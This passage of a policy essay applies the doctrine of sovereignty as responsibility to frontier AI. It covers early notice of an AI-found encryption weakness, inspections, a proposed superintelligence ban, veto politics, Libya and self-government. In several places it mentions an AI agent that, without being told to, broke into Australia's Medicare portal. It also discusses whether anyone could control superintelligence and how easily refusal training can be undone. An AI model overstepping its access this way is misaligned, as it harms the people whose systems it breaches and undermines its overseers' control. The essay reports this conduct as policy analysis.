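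Early notice was desirable in the Medicare case because Australia could have repaired its portal, but here it could have done harm. Nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics itself, so people have to replace the affected systems, which can take years. Each government that learned the method could exploit or leak it, and even the news that a weakness existed might encourage others to look for it.

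The doctrine therefore supports a claim to a warning much better than a claim to the method. Once the United States had confirmed that some current encryption was weaker than other governments thought, and could advise them what to do, it could have told their cybersecurity agencies in confidence. It could then have warned the public when the guidance was ready. Britain received a confidential warning, but many other countries apparently had to rely on the public one, although their banks and hospitals may use the same cryptography.

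Washington could answer that it told only governments it trusted to keep the secret. Foreigners could accept this reason if Washington applied the test consistently. The test would certainly exclude China, since VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. Chinese citizens depend on secure communications as much as anyone, but their government could reasonably have claimed only a general warning at the same time as the rest of the world.

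Foreigners also have a particular reason to want an explanation from the NSA. The agency spies on other countries as well as protecting American networks, so it might benefit if foreigners kept using weak encryption a little longer. There is no evidence that this influenced the timing of its warning, which came sooner than the companies had expected. But the discovery dates are secret, so outsiders cannot measure the delay. A trustee would at least have to explain the delay later, once publishing the dates no longer helped attackers.

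### Notice between the two developer states

The United States and China have taken a small step toward telling each other about AI incidents. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After another meeting in November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

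A channel could be very useful if an AI agent broke into a military network and the other side had to decide quickly whether this was an attack. But setting one up does not in itself oblige either government to use it, and it does not help third countries such as Australia, which would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

### Inspection and agreed limits

AI inspection is still voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models only with the companies' cooperation, as former British defence secretary Des Browne points out in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. R2H gives other states a reason to ask for more, and the 2001 commission listed fact-finding missions among its preventive measures, but neither gives inspectors a right to enter. As with weapons, compulsory inspection will probably depend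 on an agreement about limits that binds rivals too.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines the two. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train any model, restrict some research, and track AI chips to check that members comply. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar proposal in less detail. He argues that a ban is enforceable because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company builds the machines for making them, and the data centres are visible by satellite. He also warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

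Members of such a treaty would have consented to its limits, so even sovereignty as control would support holding them to those limits. But Miotti also wants members to use export controls and sanctions against anyone outside the treaty who tries to build superintelligence. A state that never signed could object that it had broken no promise, and the members would need something like R2H to answer that objection.

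Browne offers another answer, that superintelligence "would strip all states of their sovereignty", including the state that built it. On this view, a ban protects sovereignty, so even a government that understands sovereignty as control has reason to support one. The argument works only if nobody could control such a system, which experts dispute. A government that expects to control superintelligence may see it as a way to increase its power.

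### Binding AI systems to respect sovereignty

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that AI will give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance that no other country could resist. A rival might attack first if this seemed about to happen. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI could provide such an advantage, but a frightened government might act before finding out. They suggest that the United States show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could.

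One proposal is for developers to write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave, and to train the systems to comply. In the most ambitious version, every American AI system would refuse to help destroy another state, even if the US government ordered it to. Sovereignty usually protects a developer state from outside claims, but under this proposal the state would limit its own power to protect other states' sovereignty.

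Patell and Guest acknowledge that rivals might not believe the promise. A country that intends to dominate others has even more to gain from looking harmless until it is strong enough, so it will also make the promise and accept the sacrifices it requires. Leaders and their aims also change. Training does not reliably make a system refuse, and someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo that training. Rivals would also have to verify that known systems comply and that no secret ones exist, while American developers would not want inspectors to learn how their systems work. If AI systems help to build their successors, each would have to pass on the same limits, which could make a badly chosen limit very hard to remove.

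They therefore treat the specification as one signal among several. A more speculative signal is for the United States to place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its word. They think restraint is more feasible if rivals are already unsure about what AI can do or what America intends, because restraint then only has to make an attack seem less necessary. That seems right, but the proposal is aimed at governments that might start a war, and it would help a country worried about accidents less. Nobody told the agent in the Medicare case to violate Australia's sovereignty, so a specification would have helped only if it covered internal agents and the training had worked.

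### Stopping, sanctions and force

Even a developer's own government may struggle to stop a line of research. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause their work on the mathematics behind encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. A foreign government that demanded a halt would get the same reply, which would be fair unless the halt also covered rivals and someone could verify it. Residual responsibility is the best basis for an order from outside, but outsiders have yet to show that either developer state is unable or unwilling to control the danger.

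Sanctions come in two legal forms. A country may generally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines without proving wrongdoing by the buyer, unless a trade agreement forbids the refusal. This gives the Netherlands and Taiwan more potential influence over AI than most outsiders have. But a sanction that would break the sender's own obligations is lawful only as a response to an earlier breach by the target, and a breach is difficult to prove because no treaty on frontier AI exists. The most important export controls now in force are those of the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China mainly to protect its own security and technological lead. Miotti also describes how in June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Neither measure held a developer state to account for endangering outsiders.

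Force is the hardest measure to justify by the doctrine's own criteria. There is no clear evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and force would not be a last resort, because outsiders have barely tried milder measures. The United States and China could each veto it in the Security Council. Force would also be unlikely to do more good than harm. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and the country attacked might respond by building AI faster and with less care. Force against a smaller developer state would be less dangerous, but the attackers would still lack clear evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

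## Who would judge that a state had failed, and would the strong be bound?

Deng wanted governments that neglect their duties to answer to outsiders. But the outsiders with the power to act are mostly other states, and the strongest states rarely answer to anyone. This old objection to sovereignty as responsibility matters a great deal for frontier AI, because the United States and China lead in building it and each can veto any Security Council action against itself.

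### The veto

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty found it "unconscionable" that a single veto could override everyone else in a grave humanitarian crisis. It saw no realistic chance of amending the UN Charter, so it only asked the permanent members not to use the veto where their vital interests were not at stake. The United States and China both treat AI as vital to their security and economies, so either could claim the vital-interests exception whenever another state raised the subject.

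The commission's criteria for force also favoured the strong, since they would probably rule out war against other major powers as well as the permanent members. The commission conceded that this raised a question of double standards, but argued that being unable to intervene in every case is no reason never to intervene. It still wanted states to consider sanctions and other pressure against major powers, and gave the example of Indonesia, which accepted foreign peacekeepers in East Timor in 1999. But Indonesia had no veto and was relying on international loans to recover from a financial crisis. The United States or China could veto any Council sanctions, so other states would have to impose their own.

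Later attempts to restrain the veto have attracted many supporters, but not the states whose support matters most. A group of small and medium-sized states drafted the *Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action against genocide, crimes against humanity* (2015), which appears under that title on the website of the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. The code asks all Council members not to vote against credible resolutions to prevent or halt mass atrocities. It had 130 supporters by January 2024, according to ACT's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct* (2024). France and Mexico lead a similar initiative aimed at the permanent members. It reached 118 supporters in May 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto*.

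Britain and France support the code, but neither has used its veto since 1989, as the UK Government's *I'm proud to say that the United Kingdom is signing up* points out. The United States, China and Russia have not joined. Just Security noted that China and Russia had blocked four resolutions on atrocities in Syria, and Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) shows more recent vetoes by all three countries. One was China's 2022 veto of a draft about North Korea's weapons programmes, which is the closest case to AI because it concerned a dangerous technology. Neither initiative would have covered that veto, because both are limited to mass atrocities. The United States and China could therefore sign both and still veto any resolution about AI.

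Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days, which gives other governments a chance to demand an explanation. This fits the idea that a sovereign should account for its conduct, but the debate does not overturn the veto.

### If the Council is blocked

The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can still put an AI incident on the Council's agenda over American or Chinese objections. They could then hear a briefing and question the government concerned in public, but they could not order it to do anything.

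The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The People's Republic of China has never given a general acceptance, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s, during a case Nicaragua brought over American support for rebels there. Nicaragua won and asked the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States vetoed the resolution. Strong states sometimes accept judges when they want the same judges to bind others. The United States lost many trade disputes at the World Trade Organization and often changed its rules afterwards. But it then blocked appointments to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

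The General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion without any particular state's consent, as it did on climate change. An opinion on AI would not bind the United States or China, but it could clarify whether the no-harm rule covers damage done through computers, which would help later complainants. Requesting one may be the most useful step weaker states could take together.

The Assembly can also meet in emergency session when the Council is deadlocked, and recommend action by a two-thirds majority. The commission thought such a vote would carry great moral and political weight, but doubted that supporters of an intervention could often win one. Even a large majority may have little effect. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after 141 states voted in March 2022 to demand that it withdraw.

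Market pressure can work without a vote. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever the companies are based. But such a law mostly does not cover systems that a developer keeps for its own use, like the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. A developer state can also retaliate. In 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries that regulate American technology companies. Market pressure mainly helps countries with large markets.

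### Strong states judging weak ones

The political scientist Mohammed Ayoob argued in 2002 that putting conditions on sovereignty revived the nineteenth-century "standard of civilization", by which European powers decided which peoples deserved legal equality. He also pointed out that many former colonies were still building functioning states, a process that had been long and violent in Europe too. Weiss (2004), in *The Sunset of Humanitarian Intervention?*, counts him among the harshest opponents of the responsibility to protect (R2P), but notes that even he granted it "considerable moral force". Ayoob worried mainly about who decides, and suggested a larger body in which no state had a veto.

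Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan scholar of colonialism, criticized R2P more broadly after the conflict in Darfur. He argued that it let strong countries keep their sovereignty while making people in much of Africa and the Middle East wards of outside powers, which punished whom they chose and answered to nobody. He cited the International Criminal Court, whose early cases were all African. His argument overlooks some African choices, since African governments referred several of those cases themselves and the African Union had given itself a right to intervene before the UN accepted R2P. Still, his description of a ward fits someone in Nairobi who depends on US officials to make AI safe but has no vote in the United States.

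Philip Cunliffe (2016), in *From ISIS to ICISS*, explains how a doctrine about duties can leave strong states so free. The 2001 commission gave the responsibility to protect (R2P) to states, regional organisations, the UN and others, and Cunliffe argues that a duty shared this widely binds no one in particular. In practice, he says, strong states get a "discretionary entitlement" to intervene when it suits them. He adds that an intervening state used to have to explain why it was breaking the rule against intervention, but under R2P the target has to explain why others should leave it alone.

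Weiss believes such fears are misplaced because the usual problem is too little intervention. He cites a Red Cross survey of civilians in twelve war-torn societies, in which two-thirds wanted more intervention and only 10 per cent wanted none. This is good evidence that would-be rescuers aren't the only ones who want intervention. But it doesn't refute Cunliffe's argument, because strong states that intervene only when it suits them will leave many people without help and may also abuse the interventions they do make. The 2005 agreement supports Cunliffe's reading, since governments promised only to consider action case by case.

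Like Evans's objections to the duty to prevent, Cunliffe's point about justification counts mainly against force, not against requests for safety records. His point about duties that belong to no one is harder to answer. If a developer state ignores a small country's complaint about AI, residual responsibility passes to other states in general, but no particular state has to help.

### Libya

Libya shows how far strong states can stretch an authorisation. In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and the protests turned into an armed revolt. The Security Council first imposed an arms embargo and sanctions on the leadership, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Gaddafi's troops were close to the rebel city of Benghazi, and he promised to show its defenders no mercy. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to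 none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, imposed a no-fly zone and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Cunliffe observes that by abstaining rather than using their vetoes, China and Russia did what the 2001 commission had asked of permanent members, which he calls the least likely prescription in its report.

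Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire and talks. Gaddafi accepted, but the rebels refused because he would have stayed in office. NATO kept bombing while some governments armed the rebels, who took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October. Libya later fell into civil war, and by late 2014 Islamic State fighters had taken the town of Derna.

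Russia, China, South Africa and others accused NATO of turning a mandate to protect civilians into one for regime change. NATO's defenders could answer that civilians were in danger as long as Gaddafi commanded an army. The commission had allowed for disabling a dangerous regime, and said that what this required would vary from case to case. That defence works well for the first strikes but is much weaker for the months afterwards, when the intervening governments made little effort to find out whether a ceasefire could also protect civilians. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the operation had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change.

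In November 2011 Brazil proposed a remedy, "responsibility while protecting". States would exhaust peaceful means first, any force would stay within the Council's mandate and do no more harm than it was meant to prevent, and the Council would monitor how states carried out its resolutions. Western governments objected that a fixed sequence of steps could delay a rescue, and Brazil softened that requirement. The Council never set up the monitoring, and Brazil soon stopped promoting the idea. The sequence could have led to more deaths in Benghazi, but monitoring was a sound proposal. Its main weakness was that a permanent member taking part in the operation could veto any new limits on it.

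Monitoring would suit AI inspections too, because inspectors can also exceed their mandate. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to spy on Saddam's government. A government that sends experts to check a foreign laboratory's safety might likewise want to learn the laboratory's trade secrets or find a reason to slow a competitor. The states that authorise an inspection could limit it to named safety questions, set an end date and choose inspectors from countries with no frontier AI developers.

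### Trusteeship and empire

Colonial history gives critics another reason to distrust powerful states that claim to act for other people's good. Benvenisti discusses the work of the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice, who shows that humanitarian trusteeship served the economic interests of empires. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, thought the earth belonged to all humankind, and used the idea to argue that Europeans could settle land that "savages" did not need. The powers that divided up Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 professed concern for the well-being of its inhabitants. When the United States claimed a right to protect Latin American republics, its secretary of state, Elihu Root, said that sovereignty was "held upon the condition of performing the duties of sovereignty". Many decades before Deng, Root used the idea of conditional sovereignty to defend American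 dominance over weaker neighbours.

Evan Fox-Decent and Ian Dahlman examine how European powers used trusteeship to rule indigenous peoples. They quote C. S. Lewis's warning that a tyranny exercised for its victims' good may be the most oppressive kind. They still support trusteeship, but want trustees to consult indigenous peoples about decisions that affect their lands.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, suspected more generally that anyone who invokes humanity wants to cheat. A state that claims to fight for humanity can portray its enemy as humanity's enemy and excuse almost anything. A government could do the same with AI by saying that its own lead keeps the world safe and that its rival's laboratories threaten everyone, and then demanding limits only on the rival.

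Luban answers the colonial charge by pointing out that the former colonies are now sovereign states. Under his responsibility to humanity (R2H), every state is a trustee, so no people is merely the ward of another. He answers Schmitt by describing humanity as a people that has not yet recognised itself as one but can do so by building institutions against shared threats. On this view nobody can yet speak for humanity, which is a good reason to distrust a government that claims to, but a strong government could still make the claim.

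Luban is too confident in concluding that the fear of imperialism is "unfounded". His reply removes the legal hierarchy between trustee and ward but leaves the inequality of power. Kenya and the United States would be trustees for each other's citizens, but an American decision about AI could affect most Kenyans, while a Kenyan decision would hardly affect Americans. If each government judged that the other had failed, only the United States could do much about it.

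Benvenisti replies in his summary for Opinio Juris that trustee sovereignty lets foreigners take part in a state's decisions but gives no state a right to intervene in another. He also denies that trusteeship is a purely Western idea, since Gandhi used it to argue that the rich hold their wealth on behalf of the poor.

This duty to consult works better among unequal states, because it gives even a very strong state no new power to coerce. But a right to be heard can also favour the strong. If Kenya planned to regulate AI, the US government and American companies could demand a hearing too, with more lawyers than Kenya's ministry employs. Benvenisti could address this by making the duty heavier for states whose decisions have greater effects abroad, which would fit his aim of limiting powerful countries. Even so, a strong state could hear objections and then ignore them.

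### Making accusers answer

Another safeguard is to hold states responsible for what they say about one another. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed a way to do this in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). States that wanted to attack before a threat was imminent would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present evidence to the Security Council. Afterwards an impartial body would check whether their statements had been accurate and their use of force proportionate. It would also examine the states that had opposed action, and either side could face sanctions. If the Council blocked the attack, the states that supported it could take their case to a coalition of democracies with its own rules of accountability.

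After the invasion of Iraq, such a body could have compared American claims about weapons with what the searchers found, but it is doubtful that anyone would then have imposed sanctions on the United States. Lango (2005), in *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, objects on legal grounds that letting the coalition start a war without the Council's authority conflicts with the UN Charter. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects on moral grounds that Buchanan and Keohane do not show why a state is liable to attack for aggression that others merely expect of it, which a justification of preventive attack must do. This moral objection is even stronger for AI, because a state that develops it carelessly may intend no aggression.

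In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane argued against the coalition they had earlier proposed. They expected China and Russia to regard it as a hostile alliance, which could damage cooperation on other problems such as climate change. They still denied that only the Council may authorise force, since it had repeatedly failed to stop atrocities and its permanent members were "highly unlikely" to give up the veto. They proposed instead that a fragile democracy authorise chosen states in advance to intervene if, for example, a violent coup overthrew it. A legitimate government could revoke the agreement at any time, and the Council could cancel it by a vote in which the veto did not apply.

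Parts of both schemes would be more useful for AI without the use of force. A developer state could agree in advance to let named foreign experts examine a laboratory after a specified kind of incident. Because the state would have chosen these judges itself, it would find it hard to dismiss them as imperialists. It could still revoke the agreement when it had something to hide, but other governments would notice.

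The impartial review could cover reassurances as well as accusations. If Washington told other governments that a model was safe and the model then helped someone attack their hospitals, reviewers could ask what Washington had known. They could ask the same of a government that had raised a false alarm about a rival. Like compensation, a review would come too late for the worst catastrophes, but it might make governments more careful about what they say.

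### Is selective enforcement better than none?

Some people who work on existential risk accept that rules limiting sovereignty might fall mainly on poor countries. They argue that such rules could still be worthwhile, because selective justice is no worse than no justice when the rules might prevent an enormous catastrophe. The commission reasons similarly in its reply about double standards. The failure to rescue people in Syria did not make rescue any less valuable to the people in Benghazi.

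Whether the argument works for technology depends on where the risk is. Lango uses invented figures to show how small risks add up. If each state with biological weapons had a 1 per cent chance of unintentionally causing a plague, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 per cent for ten states and 26 per cent for thirty. Disarming some of them would lower the overall risk even if others kept their weapons.

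Suppose, again with invented figures, that the United States and China each had a 5 per cent chance of causing an AI catastrophe, and that eight smaller developer states each had a 0.1 per cent chance. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10.5 per cent. Shutting down AI development in all eight smaller states would place the whole burden of enforcement on them, but reduce that chance only to 9.75 per cent.

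Enforcing the rules selectively could increase the danger if governments concluded that strength would protect them from enforcement. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. After air strikes on Libya began in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that this disarmament had been a trick to prepare the country for invasion. North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices, so the strikes did not cause its nuclear programme, but they gave the government another reason to keep its weapons. A government that expected outsiders to limit only the weaker developers of AI would likewise have a reason to catch up with the leaders quickly and in secret.

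The case for enforcing rules against smaller states is much stronger once the leading states have accepted those rules themselves. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, companies might move the work to a country outside the agreement, and that country's small share of the risk could soon become large. Pressure on it would then protect a limit that both powers were also observing.

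### A strong developer state and a weak one

These objections count more against enforcing claims on the United States or China than against the claims themselves. Washington may owe Kenyans an explanation even if Kenya cannot force it to give one. Kenya could hardly use that explanation to dominate the United States, so the risk of abuse is small. The risk is greater when the United States and China make demands on each other, because either might use a safety inspection to spy or to gain time. Inspectors from third countries would suit both better than inspectors from the rival.

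Enforcement against a weak developer state is easier but carries a greater risk of injustice. Suppose a small country rents data centres to a foreign AI company, and the United States threatens sanctions unless the work stops. If the Security Council sided with the United States, the small country could not appeal, since no court can review the Council's decisions. It would have good reason to ask whether American laboratories meet the same standard, who has checked the evidence, and whether anyone will help it supervise the company. The company's home government should also be held responsible for what the company does.

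The 2001 commission noted that states which insist on keeping their own veto have a weaker case for bypassing another state's. By the same reasoning, a state that refuses to open its own laboratories is badly placed to demand entry to another's. The small country's data centre may still be dangerous, even if the state demanding entry is hypocritical. If the evidence is good, the neighbours who would be harmed, or a group of states that have accepted the same inspections at home, would be better placed to make the demand.

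## Does the doctrine override a people's right to decide for itself?

Some critics of sovereignty as responsibility think a people should choose its own laws, economy and technology. They would object even if an impartial body held the United States, China and the small country with the rented data centre to the same standard, because outsiders would still be telling a people what it may do at home.

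### The case for self-government

People who live under a law can argue about it, vote out the government that passed it and repeal it if it turns out badly. They can't vote out a foreign government or an international panel, or repeal its decisions. Sovereignty keeps decisions with the people who have to live with them. It protects foolish decisions too, since a right to make only the choices that others approve of would be worth little. If outsiders could set sovereignty aside whenever they judged a policy irresponsible, every national choice would be provisional. A country that accepts the risks of AI in return for better medicine and higher wages has made a political choice, and its critics abroad may just be more cautious.

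The American political theorist Jean Cohen defended sovereign equality in *Whose Sovereignty?* (2004), published the year after the invasion of Iraq. She argued that it was "premature and dangerous" to abandon sovereignty and non-intervention while the United States was using cosmopolitan ideals to justify self-interested interventions. She thought sovereign equality and human rights support each other and that both need stronger international law, and she did not want to return to sovereignty as control.

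Cohen developed this position in *Globalization and Sovereignty* (2012) and conceded that a state loses its protection against intervention if it exterminates, expels or enslaves people. Luban quotes her warning in the book that the responsibility to protect (R2P) "opens a Pandora's box" of claims that invite self-serving interventions. Cohen also objected to the Security Council making general laws for all states, as it did in Resolution 1540.

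Cohen's exceptions apply to a government that exterminates or expels part of its population, because it can hardly claim to speak for the people it is attacking. A government that builds dangerous AI with its voters' support can still make that claim, so the exceptions do not cover it. Her argument is strongest against the use of force and has much less bearing on a request for reasons, which leaves the decision with the government.

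Christopher McCrudden, a human rights lawyer at Queen's University Belfast, thinks even a duty to consider foreigners is more intrusive than it sounds. In a 2013 comment on Benvenisti, he gave the example of the British debate about whether to leave the European Convention on Human Rights or obey its court on prisoners' voting rights. He supposed that British defiance encouraged governments with much worse records. Under trustee sovereignty, British politicians, and perhaps judges, would apparently have to take this into account. McCrudden concluded that a duty covering every decision that may harm someone abroad is "anything but 'modest' or 'minimal'". He also pointed out that Haiti would owe the same duties to the United States.

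McCrudden believes that states have moral duties beyond their borders, but he would look for a firmer basis for them in a state's own interests, its promises or its membership of a community. For frontier AI, the first two provide little support, because a state developing the technology may expect to gain from going ahead and no state has promised much. Membership provides more, but only if the community includes everyone the technology endangers, which comes close to the appeal to common humanity that he finds poorly supported.

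Benvenisti conceded that the duties he proposed for states were less minimal than he had suggested. He added that a state must account for failing to improve foreigners' lives, as well as for harming them. But he insisted that the state keeps the final decision, and cited a case then before the International Court of Justice. Japan was issuing permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Australia argued that Japan had to show the research was genuine. Benvenisti thought Japan would have to supply better evidence and listen to its critics, but could then go ahead and at worst face public shaming.

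In 2014 the court went further, finding that the permits were not for scientific research and ordering Japan to revoke them. A duty to give reasons can therefore become a duty to stop if a court can decide whether the reasons are good enough, which supports McCrudden's worry. Benvenisti had left open how far courts should review such decisions, partly because courts might stifle democratic debate. But Japan had joined the whaling treaty and accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the treaty and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, so the final decision remained with the Japanese government.

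### When caution costs citizens something

A developer state gives up little by listening to foreigners, but it could lose medical advances, jobs, tax revenue or a military advantage by slowing down AI. Its citizens would bear these losses, and a government that ignored them would be failing in its first responsibility.

Benvenisti's basic rule requires a state to accommodate foreigners only where it loses nothing by doing so. Luban observes that this limit avoids conflict between a state's duties to citizens and to outsiders. But it also leaves almost no duty to slow the development of a dangerous technology, because nearly any delay leaves somebody worse off. The state must still explain its decisions, listen to outsiders and take the precautions it can take without loss.

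Benvenisti's exception for catastrophes could support a duty to accept a delay that brings losses, but he set no limit on how large those losses could be. A passage from Emer de Vattel that Benvenisti quotes elsewhere suggests one. Vattel thought that a state should help another in real need if it can do so "without neglecting the duties it owes to itself". By that standard, a government could ask its companies to give up some profit for foreigners' safety, but would not have to leave its own people defenceless.

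Vattel and Benvenisti were writing mainly about helping foreigners, and a duty not to endanger them can require a state to give up more. A factory owner may not poison a neighbour's well even if installing a filter would reduce the workers' wages, and the no-harm rule already obliges states to pay for reasonable precautions. So a developer state cannot use Benvenisti's limit to excuse carelessness, though the limit does matter when foreigners want more than due care.

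Luban's short answer to this conflict is that a state's own citizens are part of humanity, so they also benefit when the state controls a shared threat.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Americans make up only about 4 per cent of humanity. Take the invented training run from earlier, with its 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. That amounts to 820,000 expected deaths, about 34,000 of them American. Suppose a year of safety work would remove the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved 50,000 Americans and 200,000 people elsewhere. If the US government counts only Americans now alive, it should go ahead, because doing so would prevent 16,000 more American deaths than it would be expected to cause. If it counts everyone now alive, it should wait, because going ahead would be expected to cause 570,000 more deaths than it would prevent.

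Luban thinks a government's own people include the grandchildren of its present citizens, whose interests should not count for less because they come later. Later generations would get the medicines even if the government waited, but they would never exist if the training run killed everyone. A government that counted only Americans, including those not yet born, would therefore have good reason to wait.

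This reply is much weaker for a disaster that people survive. If an AI system helped criminals attack badly defended hospitals in poor countries, most Americans and their descendants might be unharmed. Luban's argument is therefore strongest for human extinction, the danger experts dispute most, and weaker for the more plausible harms to foreigners.

### May voters choose to endanger foreigners?

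Voters may not care about foreigners or future generations. Luban answers that democratic majorities have no general right to do whatever they want. They cannot authorise an aggressive war or massive human rights violations, so their right to decide depends on what they are deciding. He admits that neglecting responsibilities to humanity is not in itself a breach of international law today. The two examples therefore show that democracy has limits, but not that endangering foreigners exceeds them.

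Building AI differs from aggression in that it involves no attack, the builders may intend no harm, and harm may never occur. It resembles aggression in that the people who might die had no vote. But this is also true of many activities that nobody wants to forbid. For example, an airliner taking off from one country may crash on a village in another, and the villagers have no say in the airline's safety rules.

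Exposing foreigners to risk looks more like a rights violation when the possible harm is very grave and the government refuses precautions it could reasonably take. A majority has no more right to be reckless with foreigners' lives than a motorist has to drive drunk through the next town. Voters still have a wide range of choices, because reasonable people disagree about how much risk a given benefit is worth.

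France's nuclear tests show how hard it is to say where a people's right to decide for itself ends. France exploded nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. It was a democracy, it considered the tests necessary for its defence, and it said the fallout was harmless. Australia and New Zealand objected that radioactive material was landing on their territory without their consent. In 1973 the International Court of Justice told France to avoid tests that caused such fallout while the case continued, but France carried on. The following year France announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court closed the case without deciding whether the fallout had been unlawful.

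*Sovereignty and the Right to Be Left Alone*, by the legal theorist Kumm (2016), answers the objection better than Luban's two exceptions do. Kumm presumes that each state should decide matters for itself, but this presumption lapses when a decision has "justice-sensitive externalities", meaning only those effects on foreigners that raise a question of whether the state is treating them unjustly. One of his examples is a state that builds nuclear power stations near its border under safety standards that its neighbours consider dangerously low.

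Kumm argues that such a state must take its neighbours' interests into account, but that good intentions are not enough. If the two sides reasonably disagree about what justice requires, neither has the authority to settle the question alone, however democratic it is. The state must help create international law that can settle it, and then submit to that law. This is a strong reply to the case for self-government, because a people's right to decide how much danger to accept for itself does not imply a right to decide how much its neighbours must accept.

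McCrudden's British example exposes a difficulty, because almost any important decision may affect someone abroad, and somebody has to judge which effects raise a question of justice. A grave risk to life clearly does. For AI, the more important limit is that Kumm's argument gives authority to a suitably designed system of international law, not to rival governments. No such system exists yet for frontier AI. His argument therefore supports a duty on the United States and China to negotiate one and obey it, but it gives neither country authority over the other until such a system exists.

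Cohen could accept much of this, since she also wants stronger international law. Benhabib (2016), in *The new sovereigntism and transnational law*, is more critical of the fear that treaties and international courts threaten democratic self-determination. But the human rights courts in that debate protect people from their own governments. A court that protected foreigners from a country's AI policy would find it harder to convince that country's voters that it strengthened their democracy.

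### Building AI carefully and not building it

When France moved its nuclear tests underground, it reduced the fallout over its neighbours and kept its weapons. Similarly, outsiders might ask a developer state to require tests before a model's release, better protection against theft, or monitoring of agents while they run. Its people would still decide whether to have frontier AI and what to use it for. Outsiders who demanded that the country not build such systems at all would take that decision away from its people, and would need much stronger evidence.

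A standard that nobody can meet is in effect a ban. Scientists cannot currently guarantee that an AI agent will obey instructions, so a rule requiring that guarantee would ban AI agents until they can. A ban may be justified if the danger is grave enough, but its supporters should defend it openly as a ban. One way to tell a standard from a ban is to ask whether a willing developer could comply today and still finish the system.

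The burden of a limit also depends on what the country gives up. Military advantage is relative, so a state loses little security by slowing down if its rivals verifiably slow down too. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Response* (2021), the political philosopher Carmen Pavel describes a general form of this, the "paradox of commitment", in which states can sometimes increase their sovereign power only by accepting limits that bind the others as well. This is a good reason for a developer state to prefer an agreement to a unilateral delay.

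Reciprocity does not make up for lost medical benefits, since a patient who dies waiting for a drug gains nothing when laboratories abroad also pause. The loss may be smaller than it first appears, because specialised systems that predict the shapes of proteins or read medical scans do not need the largest general-purpose models, though nobody knows how much more medical benefit the largest models would add.

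Foreigners would bear part of this loss too. Benvenisti thinks states must account for failing to help outsiders, so the US government would have to consider the patient in Lagos who wants a new malaria drug as well as the one who fears a cyberattack on the hospital. He cites an Indian Supreme Court decision that refused extended patent protection to the drug company Novartis and endorsed parliament's wish to make medicines available to poor people abroad. The duty to consider foreigners therefore does not always require a government to go slowly.

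### Countries without frontier AI

A country that has not yet built frontier AI can also object that rules limiting new development would let the United States and China keep what they already have, while other countries would need permission to catch up. Its people would lose a choice that Americans and Chinese had already exercised.

Governments have understandable reasons for wanting control over AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists national security, economic growth, support for local languages and influence over international rules. It concludes that almost no country can control everything AI requires, from minerals and chips to data and skilled people, and recommends that states manage their dependence through alliances and a wider choice of suppliers. That is probably good advice, although the two think tanks that published the paper receive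 donations from Google and Microsoft, which sell AI services abroad. But a country that cannot avoid dependence today may be able to reduce it later, unless a treaty makes it permanent.

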